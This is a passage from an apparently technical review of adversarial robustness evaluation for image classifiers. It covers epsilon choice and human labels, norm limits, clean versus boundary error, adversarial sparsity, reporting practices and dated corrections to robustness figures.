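| Infinity-norm ε | Made by the procedure | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
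| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Both values of ε are below 0.44, so half the smallest distance is not a safe limit. The 21% may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues required at least 70% of people to agree on the new label. But Jacobsen and colleagues reported the same 21% a year earlier and wrote that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images.

A proof of robustness doesn't show that ε is the right size. A network by Zhang and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images from the procedure at that ε, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees a label that people consider wrong.

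Tramèr and colleagues also argue that training for robustness makes this failure more common. On images at ε = 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 never did. That comparison is weak because it covers only 21 images and because the undefended network in the 2019 paper never agreed with people either. Better evidence comes from a series of networks trained at ε from 0 to 0.4, which agreed with people on the relabelled images less often as the training ε increased.

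All this evidence is from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large ε. CIFAR-10 models are far less robust, so they have fewer chances to keep the same prediction when a perturbation changes the true class. Some developers have nevertheless aimed for robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, and Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of that size could gradually turn an image of one class into another.

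### Human labels at 8/255

On CIFAR-10, a standard attack can accidentally change an image's correct label. If the model is fairly robust, the attack can succeed by making the image look like something else.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 no longer fitted their label. For 39% of the 727, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the model. The remaining images had no clearly visible object of the right class.

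| | All 10,000 test images | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The model's figure rises because its 7,371 correct answers are divided by 9,273 images instead of 10,000. The human estimate is close to 90%, where the team's scaling formula levels off. If both are about right, a model with 74% robust accuracy is much closer to human performance than it appears on a scale that runs to 100%.

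The study had only three judges, though, all from the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and put some images in an online quiz so that others can add labels. The human estimate also assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right. The attack targeted the model, so 90.46% is not the robust accuracy of people. An attack against human vision, if someone could run one, might lower it considerably.

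Removing the 727 images can also overstate the model's robustness. AutoAttack supplies only one successful image for each of them, and although that image no longer fits its label, the ball may still contain another that does fit and also fools the model. The revised figure would leave out that weakness. An alternative is to keep all 10,000 test images and disregard only the changes that alter the correct label. On the judges' labels, the model's accuracy under this attack would then be between 73.71%, if every one of the 727 balls contains a valid adversarial example, and 80.98%, if none does.

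The 79.49% isn't comparable with other models' leaderboard figures, because an attack on a different model would produce a different set of invalid images. To remove such images fairly from a comparison, people would have to judge the attacked images for both models.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes a similar argument for CIFAR-100. It defends a model that other researchers had reduced to near-zero accuracy with perturbations larger than 8/255. With the limit enforced, the model's preliminary robust accuracy was above 20%, and some of the successful attacks seemed to change what a person would see. That is plausible given the CIFAR-10 results, but researchers defending a model have an obvious interest in reclassifying its failures, so labels from independent judges would be more convincing.

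### How visible a change of 8/255 is

Recent evidence suggests that some changes within 8/255 are visible, although papers often describe them as imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked images at 8/255 and measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from the originals. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The paper calls the attack's changes small but says that close inspection reveals some of them.

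The same ε can also distort different images by different amounts. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, has an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average rises to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

In a user study for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looked at 50 images, half of them altered, and tried to pick out the altered ones. They flagged 27.4% of the altered images at an ε of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale) and 42% at 16. Some of the correct flags were probably guesses, since people also flagged unaltered images, more often at 8 than at 16.

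An ε can be small enough for measuring robust accuracy even if people can see the perturbation, as long as they would still give the image its original label. For example, a person may notice faint speckles on a picture of a horse and still be certain that it is a horse.

### Norms and human similarity

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. It isn't necessary because slight shifts and rotations can produce large distances in every usual norm.

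To show that it isn't sufficient, they recruited 399 people online and showed each person one of three kinds of image: unaltered images, adversarial examples intended to look like the originals, and adversarial examples of about the same size intended to mislead people as well. For CIFAR-10, they designed the attack to raise SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, for the second kind and lower it for the third. For the 0-norm, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand to mislead people. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

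| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to look similar | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the last row, both kinds of altered image are equally far from the originals, yet one kind misled people much more often, so a norm doesn't capture what people see. But an infinity-norm of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual ε, and a 2-norm of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. The results therefore don't establish that the standard CIFAR-10 settings are too large, and Sharif and colleagues accept that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits.

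Their participants also mislabelled 7% to 9% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. That is another reason to doubt that people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images in the later study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Jacobsen and colleagues changed an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. One change replaced the ball with a strawberry and had a 2-norm of 23.2. The other was nearly invisible and had a 2-norm of 24.3. A model that kept the same label under every change of up to 24.3 would have to call the strawberry a tennis ball. Both changes are about eight times the usual ImageNet ε of 3.0, but a much smaller object would take a much smaller change to replace. The usual ε may therefore be too large for some photographs and unnecessarily small for others.

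Some norms suit a dataset better than others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. One 7 and one 9 were 3.21 apart in the 2-norm and 0.996 apart in the infinity-norm. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 produces a noisy 7 that is 8.4 from the original in the 2-norm, further away than the 9. In the infinity-norm, the noisy 7 is much closer than the 9, and a person would also judge it to be closer. The infinity-norm has this advantage because MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and the table of distances between classes suggests that the advantage is much smaller for traffic signs.

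A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is probably unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so finding one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

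Alternatives to Lp norms can also misjudge how similar two images look. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another person's face swapped in, but only 0.87 between the portrait and a noisy copy of itself, where a higher score means more similar. They recommend testing with people as well as with a distance measure.

### Whether attackers keep within a norm

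Even a norm that matched human vision might not describe a realistic attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make altered inputs indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling case. Yet more than fifty papers had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may add only a perturbation with a small norm.

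Their examples give attackers much more freedom:

- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the match watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. The viewers want the stream, so they tolerate obvious changes.
- A spammer can design an image from scratch and has no original to stay close to.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

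People who upload files can change pixel values at will and have little reason to keep each change within 8/255, which weakens the case for norm-bounded tests of copyright filters.

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a stop-sign classifier would be better if it gained robustness to tiny changes but made more mistakes on ordinary signs. A car has to cope with missing and fallen signs anyway.

Defenders of norm-bounded robustness usually reply that it is a clearly defined toy problem that researchers still haven't solved. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticism, call it "a useful benchmark task". Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if nobody can make a classifier robust on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10, making much larger models robust may be impractical or even impossible. This is a good reason to keep studying the problem, but a poor one for buying one product over another.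 Papers that cite security as their motivation should still say which attacker would stay within the limit. The human study also found that people misclassify some of the images behind the remaining error on CIFAR-10, which complicates the claim that the problem is unsolved.

### Whether attacks at 8/255 are too easy to detect

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) say that AutoAttack at the standard setting of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because simple software can spot the altered images.

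Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into patterns of different frequencies, then a standard classifier to decide whether the frequencies look natural. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and counted the attacks that both fooled the network and escaped the detector. One version of the detector sees only the image and uses a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees. None of the AutoAttack images escaped this version, but 53% of the images from DeepFool and 43% from Carlini and Wagner's 2-norm attack, both older attacks, did.

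The network had no adversarial training, which probably explains much of the difference. AutoAttack's gradient-based searches tend to use the whole budget, even if a far smaller change would fool the network, whereas the two older attacks look for the smallest change that works. Against an undefended network, that change is tiny and hard to detect. The older attacks would need larger changes to fool a robust network, so these results are weak evidence about the models at the top of RobustBench.

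Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack tests at other values of ε, but they didn't adapt any of the attacks to the detector. Gilmer and colleagues had explained four years earlier that if the attacker has to choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a detector on them, but an attacker who moves second can look for images that fool both the network and the detector. Carlini and Wagner had already used such attacks to defeat many earlier detectors, so a detector's success against attacks that weren't adapted to it is weak evidence of security.

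The random forest's published scores imply that it also flagged about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, assuming half of its test images were unaltered. A system that rejected those images would lose a good deal of clean accuracy.

A change that software can detect may still leave the correct label intact, and this matters most for choosing ε. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack alters images beyond reasonable class boundaries, but showing this requires human labels, which a frequency detector doesn't provide. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people still gave the correct label to most of the successful adversarial images at 8/255.

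### What networks accept outside the balls

Robust accuracy covers only small neighbourhoods around test images. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the much larger set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, wherever those images lie. They started from random noise, changed it step by step until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio:

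participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

D is the number of values in an image, and each λ is the variance of the images in one direction. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in only one direction and D if they vary equally in all D directions.

The ratio was about 10 for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network accepted as that class. Those images looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. They argue that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to all the other classes.

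Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower ratio, but even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. However, a few of their classes produced recognisable pictures. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these included a horse, a dog and a deer, whose classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

The comparison with photographs isn't quite fair. People would recognize a cat in many images that no photographer would take, including a cat photograph with faint noise on every pixel. The search also starts from different noise each time, so if it stops after a short distance, the images keep most of that noise's variety. The 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks, which typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly. That could explain part of the correlation with robust accuracy.

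The noise images are still striking because a network that confidently calls noise a cat is wrong whether or not an ε of 8/255 is slightly too large. A test confined to small balls around photographs would never find this mistake.

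## What robust accuracy hides at its own epsilon

A robust accuracy of 60% doesn't show why the other 40% of images count as failures. The model may misclassify some of them with no attack at all, and lose the others only when someone perturbs them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) separate the two in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced the TRADES training method:

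robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and clean error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can make it misclassify. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so a reader can calculate it for any paper that reports both.

The table does this for the average model on each RobustBench leaderboard, using means from Bunzel. All figures are percentages of the test images.

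| Leaderboard | Wrong without an attack | Flipped by AutoAttack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm | 12.5 | 34.1 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 8.2 | 15.4 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, infinity-norm | 33.4 | 34.5 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, infinity-norm | 26.9 | 26.4 | 46.7 |

On ImageNet, half of the average model's robust error consists of ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10 in the infinity-norm, the share is about a quarter.

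Zhang and Xing's team also give an artificial example in which a useless classifier has higher robust accuracy than a perfect one. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label switches between positive and negative at intervals of ε. The example is extreme because every point is within ε of a switch. A classifier that labels every point correctly therefore has a clean accuracy of 100% but a robust accuracy of zero, while one that always predicts "positive" scores 50% on both.

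### Equal robust accuracy, different clean accuracy

Here are two invented models with a robust accuracy of 60%, tested on 100 images.

| | Wrong without an attack | Flipped by an attack | Withstands the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 5 | 35 | 60 |
| Model D | 30 | 10 | 60 |

If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, and succeed whenever success is possible, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

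With 10% of inputs under attack, C is right 91.5% of the time and D 69%. The two are equally accurate only if attackers alter every input, so C is the better choice for most systems.

D is preferable if its owner can find the ordinary mistakes in advance and work around them. Suppose a copyright filter must recognise 100 registered pictures. The owner tests it on the originals and assigns people to watch for any it misses. With D, people have to watch for 30 pictures, and attackers can get 10 of the others past the filter. With C, people watch for only five, but attackers can get 35 of the others past. D may also be more accurate than C against perturbations larger than ε, since its accuracy fell only 10 points between zero and ε while C's fell 35, but that would need testing.

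Real networks can come close to this pattern. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in many ways. With TRADES, it had 83.34% clean accuracy and 48.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. With adversarial logit pairing, another variant of adversarial training, it had 73.98% and 48.41%. A table of only robust accuracies would show a near tie and omit the gap of more than nine points in clean accuracy.

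When robust accuracies differ too, the same formula gives a break-even point. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reports 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.71% under AutoAttack. The record MeanSparse model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 73.10% robust accuracy under the attack adapted to it. MixedNUTS would be right more often overall if attackers altered less than about 32% of the inputs. That threshold could fall if an adapted attack also lowered MixedNUTS's robust accuracy.

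### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy, but seldom give the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, makes that comparison for 186 RobustBench models. One reference is the best ordinary model listed on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Another is an ordinary model with the same architecture as the robust one, or a similar architecture if no published figure exists. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with the number of matched models in brackets.

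| Leaderboard | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm | 12.0 | 7.6 (96) | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 7.7 | 3.5 (20) | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, infinity-norm | 29.5 | 17.5 (38) | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, infinity-norm | 17.9 | 8.5 (30) | 8.5 (30) |

The losses against the best ordinary model overstate the effect of adversarial training, because they also reflect differences in architecture and training data. Comparisons between models with matching architectures are more informative, but 94 of the 184 matches, all on the CIFAR datasets, are approximate. For example, a WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

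Some of the CIFAR-100 matches also look wrong. Bunzel puts the leading model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure Bunzel gives for the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A similar network, the WideResNet-28-10, has 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the reference probably comes from the wrong dataset. The 14.0-point loss for exact matches is therefore more credible than the 17.5-point loss, though it is based on ten models.

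The study's tables are a better source than its figure captions, some of which contradict them. According to one caption, every CIFAR-10 infinity-norm model has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but their average in the tables is 87.49%.

Training both networks in the same code gives a more controlled comparison. In *PRBench*, a ResNet-18 had 94.85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 83.83% after PGD training, a loss of 11 points. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, although better architectures probably account for part of that rise.

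### How many perturbations fool the model

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure whether one perturbation in the epsilon-ball fools the model or most of them do. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that eliminates 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would be zero, the same as an undefended model's.

They propose a measure called adversarial sparsity, which is how much freedom an attacker needs to reach a successful perturbation. It covers only perturbations that use the full budget, as those from strong attacks nearly always do. In the infinity-norm, such perturbations raise or lower every pixel value by exactly ε, which puts them at the corners of the box-shaped ball. The definition for one image, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, is as follows.

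1. Pick a random corner of the box, and put the image's values in a random order.
2. Let the attacker reverse the change to any of the first m values in that order, while the rest stay fixed.
3. Find the smallest m at which the attacker can fool the model.
4. Average this m over all random corners and orders.

Suppose the only successful perturbation of a four-pixel image raises pixels 1, 2 and 3 and lowers pixel 4. The random corner raises pixels 1, 3 and 4 and lowers pixel 2, and the random order is 3, 2, 4, 1. The attacker has to reverse pixels 2 and 4, and can do so once the first three pixels in the order are free, so m is 3.

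Higher sparsity generally means fewer successful perturbations. If k successful corners are scattered at random around an image with n values, the average sparsity is roughly n − log₂ k, so halving k raises the average sparsity by about one. Real adversarial examples may cluster, so this is only a rough guide. For the 2-norm, the full-budget perturbations form a sphere, and sparsity is the average angle between a random direction and the nearest successful perturbation.

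To estimate sparsity, Olivier and Raj use a version of PGD that resets the fixed values after each step. They use binary search to find the smallest m at which this attack succeeds, and average the results over 100 random starts per image. Like robust accuracy, the estimate can be too high. They use up to 1,000 images, and only those on which the model is vulnerable, because an image with no successful perturbation has no sparsity to measure.

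The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for an infinity-norm ε of 0.03.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 88% | 0% | 56.8 |
| The same, with JPEG compression of the input | 77.1% | 0% | 80.9 |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | 92.08% | 57.5% | 209 |
| Huang, WideResNet | 89.58% | 57.5% | 227 |
| Huang, with weight averaging | 89.17% | 57.5% | 230 |

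The last three networks have the same robust accuracy, but on the images where they are vulnerable, an attacker must control about 10% more values to fool the Huang networks than to fool Rade's. The exact tie may be due to chance in a small test sample. Most of the study's infinity-norm accuracies match a count out of 240 images (57.5% is 138), for which the standard error would be about 3 points.

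Sparsity also differs between networks that all have zero robust accuracy. JPEG compression raised sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, which suggests that compression blocks some infinity-norm perturbations. In the 2-norm, compression gave no such benefit. The average angle was 0.161 radians with compression and 0.180 for the undefended network.

Comparing sparsity between models with different robust accuracies can be misleading. One network had 65.83% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 202, while a weaker one had 47.19% and 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training secures the easiest images first, which removes them from the sparsity average and leaves the images that are hardest to protect.

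### Average-case and worst-case measures

An attacker with full access to a model needs only one successful perturbation and can use the gradient to search for it. A defence that eliminates 99% of the dangerous perturbations may therefore offer almost no protection against that attacker. The number of dangerous perturbations matters more if the attacker controls only some of the pixels or can't place changes precisely. Olivier and Raj accept that accuracy should probably remain the main measure for ranking strong defences.

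Without an attacker, the concern is how often random disturbances cause errors. *PRBench* measures this as probabilistic robustness, the chance that a correct answer stays correct after random noise. These are its results, in per cent, for three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from within the stated infinity-norm limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct answers kept, noise up to 0.03 | Correct answers kept, noise up to 0.1 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
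|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 61.65 | 0.0 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 82.32 | 0.0 |
| With PGD | 83.83 | 99.63 | 96.59 | 46.34 |

The ordinary network keeps almost all its correct answers under faint noise but none under attack. Training with random noise helps against noise but not against AutoAttack. PGD training helps against both.

The two noise columns leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise, while the AutoAttack column includes them. Multiplying the noise results by clean accuracy gives accuracy over all test images, which is what the AutoAttack column reports. With noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network does better, classifying about 92.6% of all test images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the PGD-trained one. With noise up to 0.1, the PGD-trained network does better, with 81.0% compared with 58.5%.

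*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between average-case and worst-case training, since it requires the model to withstand most perturbations but lets it fail on a small proportion. That can be a sensible target for a camera with a noisy sensor, but it offers little security. In *PRBench*, the ordinary network withstood at least 99% of random perturbations on 89.82% of the images it classified correctly, yet AutoAttack fooled it on all of them.

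### Severity of errors

Robust accuracy falls by the same amount whether a network mistakes a cat for a dog or for a truck. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, measure an error's severity by how many levels up a tree of categories one must go to find a group containing both the right label and the wrong one. On a dataset of 1,010 kinds of living things, an attack cut one network's accuracy from 31.40% to 12.33%, but the average severity of its errors stayed at 3.2 levels.

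An attacker who wants severe errors can cause more of them. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) divided the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles. Under ordinary PGD, about three-quarters of two robust networks' errors stayed within the correct group. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that PGD almost never made a robust network mistake a vehicle for an animal.

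Ma and colleagues then aimed the attack at every class in the wrong group. Their PGD-trained network withstood this on 72.00% of images and their TRADES network on 79.76%, a gap of almost eight points. The two networks' ordinary robust accuracies under PGD, 47.65% and 48.89%, were only 1.2 points apart.

Grouping classes by category only roughly reflects how harmful an error is. For a self-driving car, mistaking a pedestrian for a car could be deadly, while mistaking a car for a bus may hardly matter, so the groups have to suit the application.

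## Reporting robustness so that others can compare it

A result published only as "60% robust accuracy at 8/255" leaves out most of what readers need to compare it with others. The table lists what to publish with a new model, with CIFAR-10 examples.

| Publish | For example | What a later reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and ε in pixel units | Infinity-norm, 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, before normalisation | Use the same limit without guessing the units |
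| Attack and settings | PGD, 100 steps of 1/255, 10 restarts | Run the same test on another model |
| Test images | All 10,000, or a list of those used | Test a rival on the same images |
| Result for each image | Smallest successful perturbation found | Run a paired test, or work out accuracy at any ε |
| Weights and code | The network behind the figure and the evaluation script | Try a stronger attack, or find a bug |
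| Other ε values, and a norm not used in training | 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255, and the 2-norm at 0.5 | See whether the ranking changes |
| Clean accuracy and several training runs | 88.1%; four runs, standard deviation 0.2 points | Judge the cost and the role of chance |

The number of steps matters because a model can look robust under one version of PGD and fail under another. As one of Pan's networks lost its robustness to ten-step PGD, its accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. If a paper described both tests only as "PGD at 8/255", readers could not tell them apart. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to report every attack setting and explain how they chose it. The explanation also shows how far the developers adapted the attack to the defence.

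A file with one distance for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes up only about 40 kilobytes. Later researchers can improve it by keeping the smaller of the published distance and their own for each image. AutoAttack doesn't measure distances, but its users can still list the images that the model classified correctly under attack, which is enough for a paired test at the ε they used.

Carlini and colleagues consider releasing code and weights one of the most useful things a developer can do. They mention a team that re-tested defences from a 2018 conference and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The released weights should be the ones that produced the published figure, since another training run could give a different result. They also suggest a one-line script that runs the full defence on a single input.

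Released code can also expose mistakes that reviewers miss. The developers of SABRE, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, said it cut the success rate of the best CIFAR-10 attacks at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced this result to a bug in the evaluation code, and fixing one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a component that the original paper hadn't described. It contained a second bug, and changing one more line took robust accuracy below the baseline. The paper's own figures already showed that the evaluation was wrong, as Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, but the code made it possible to identify the cause.

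### What recent papers leave out

Pan's November 2026 paper is better documented than many. It includes code, and the CIFAR-10 result comes from four training runs. But the main results cover one norm and one ε, so readers can't tell whether the method's small lead over other fast methods would hold at 4/255 or under the 2-norm.

Pan also used results from another team, which had released the FastAT benchmark's results for every epoch, including those for the running average of each network's weights. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs, the network itself had suddenly lost its robustness. Pan found that the averaged weights lost theirs 6 to 24 epochs later in four of those runs, and never in the other seven. Pan could not have done this analysis with only a table of final accuracies.

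Scionis and colleagues complain that benchmarks still use a single ε and that no available benchmark covers the 0-norm or 1-norm. RobustBench's standard record for a model has space for one ε and for both the developers' own robustness figure and the AutoAttack figure, but not for results on individual images. Developers may also share their weights only with the maintainers, in which case the model appears on the leaderboard but outsiders can't attack it.

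Code is even scarcer in at least one neighbouring field. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed 231 studies of generative networks for detecting and countering cyberattacks. Of these, 83.1% gave their hyperparameters, but only 6.9% released code and 0.9% released model files. Sharing is probably more common in research on image classifiers, since RobustBench alone offers more than 80 models for download.

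### Checks to run before publishing

Testing at several ε values also helps to check the attack, provided the values go high enough. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, reports accuracy under PGD at five ε values in each of two norms. In the infinity-norm, accuracy falls from 68.25% at 8/255 to 58.62% at 20/255, the largest value in the table. The attack ignores the defence, and the paper rightly calls the results an upper bound and reports adaptive attacks separately. A few larger values would have shown whether PGD was working at all.

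Carlini and colleagues advise raising ε until accuracy reaches zero. With an infinity-norm ε of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. The model can give that grey image only one label, so it can be correct only on test images of that class, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be at most 10%. At an ε of 1, accuracy should be zero unless the model gives every image the same label. If the measured accuracy exceeds these limits, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

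They recommend several other checks:

- Double the number of steps. If accuracy drops, the attack needed more. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, attacks with full access to the model generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps.
- Compare the attack with a one-step attack, which should never do better.
- Take about a hundred images and try a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each. If these cause errors that the main attack missed, the main attack needs work.
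- Remove the parts meant to provide robustness and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, something else is probably blocking it.
- Try any newly designed attack on a defence that other researchers have already broken.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass all these checks. Some of the strongest defences don't satisfy their whole checklist. A failed check is therefore much more informative than a passed one.

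### Rejecting a weak model early

A full evaluation takes a lot of compute, but a developer can sometimes stop a third of the way through. Scionis and colleagues propose a procedure for comparing a new model with an established one.

1. Get the rival's robustness curve from a full test, which uses 12,000 passes through the model per image.
2. Attack the new model on the same images and in the same norm, using 4,000 passes.
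3. If the new model's curve is below the rival's at every ε, reject the new model.
4. Otherwise, continue the same run to 8,000 or 12,000 passes and compare again.

Their example treats the network by Maini and colleagues as the new model and compares it with one by Gowal and colleagues. In the infinity norm, the Maini network's curve after 4,000 passes was below the Gowal network's full curve at every ε, and more passes could not have raised the Maini curve. Stopping there saves 8,000 passes per image, or 8 million for the 1,000 test images.

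The table gives robust accuracy at the standard ε, in per cent, for that pair and for a pair with a less obvious result.

| Network | Norm and ε | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini | Infinity-norm, 8/255 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Gowal | Infinity-norm, 8/255 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Chen | 1-norm, 12 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Wang | 1-norm, 12 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 10.4 |

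The second pair shows why a developer can't use the same shortcut to accept a model. After 4,000 passes, the Chen network was at 11.4%, above the Wang network's final 10.4%. It lost that lead by the end of the full test, finishing at 9.5%. The final gap is only nine images and could be chance.

Early rejection is safe for a deterministic new model, even if it masks its gradients, because any adversarial example the attack finds is real. But the rejection is valid only relative to the rival's current curve.

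### Why published figures need dates

A measured robust accuracy can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that if a paper claimed 99% and later work reduced that figure to 80%, new papers should cite 80%. Writers should also name the attack and give the date they looked up the figure.

RobustBench accepts such corrections. Anyone whose attack gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack can open an issue on the project's code page and fill in a template for external evaluations. The maintainers then add the result to the leaderboard, which has separate columns for the AutoAttack figure and the best known one. The table shows some corrections, in per cent, all at 8/255 in the infinity-norm.

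| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | Adversarial examples made on the network it was based on |
| MeanSparse added to a 2023 network, CIFAR-10 | 72.08 | 68.94 | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| MeanSparse added to a 2023 network, CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| Wang, larger 2023 network, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 42.66 | MALT, a 2024 attack |
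| Wang, smaller 2023 network, CIFAR-100 | 38.83 | 38.77 | MALT |

The corrections to Wang's two networks amount to one image and six images out of 10,000. The corrections to defences that add a special component are much larger and can change a paper's conclusion. Stable Neural ODE appeared to gain 4.7 points over its underlying network, whose best known figure is 66.56%, but after the correction it was 2.4 points worse than that network.

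A robustness figure may have stayed the same for years only because nobody has re-tested the defence. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing defences. AI may speed up re-evaluation. In the 2025 benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini et al. found that AI agents could break 37% of real published defences and 87% of simpler ones written as exercises. Newer AI models can probably break more.

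Rankings also change when maintainers fix their own software. In May 2022, the RobustBench team removed an unnecessary resize and crop from its ImageNet tests on corrupted images, and the order of the top two models changed. The software version is therefore worth recording along with the date.

### DEEPSEC, a shared comparison that went wrong

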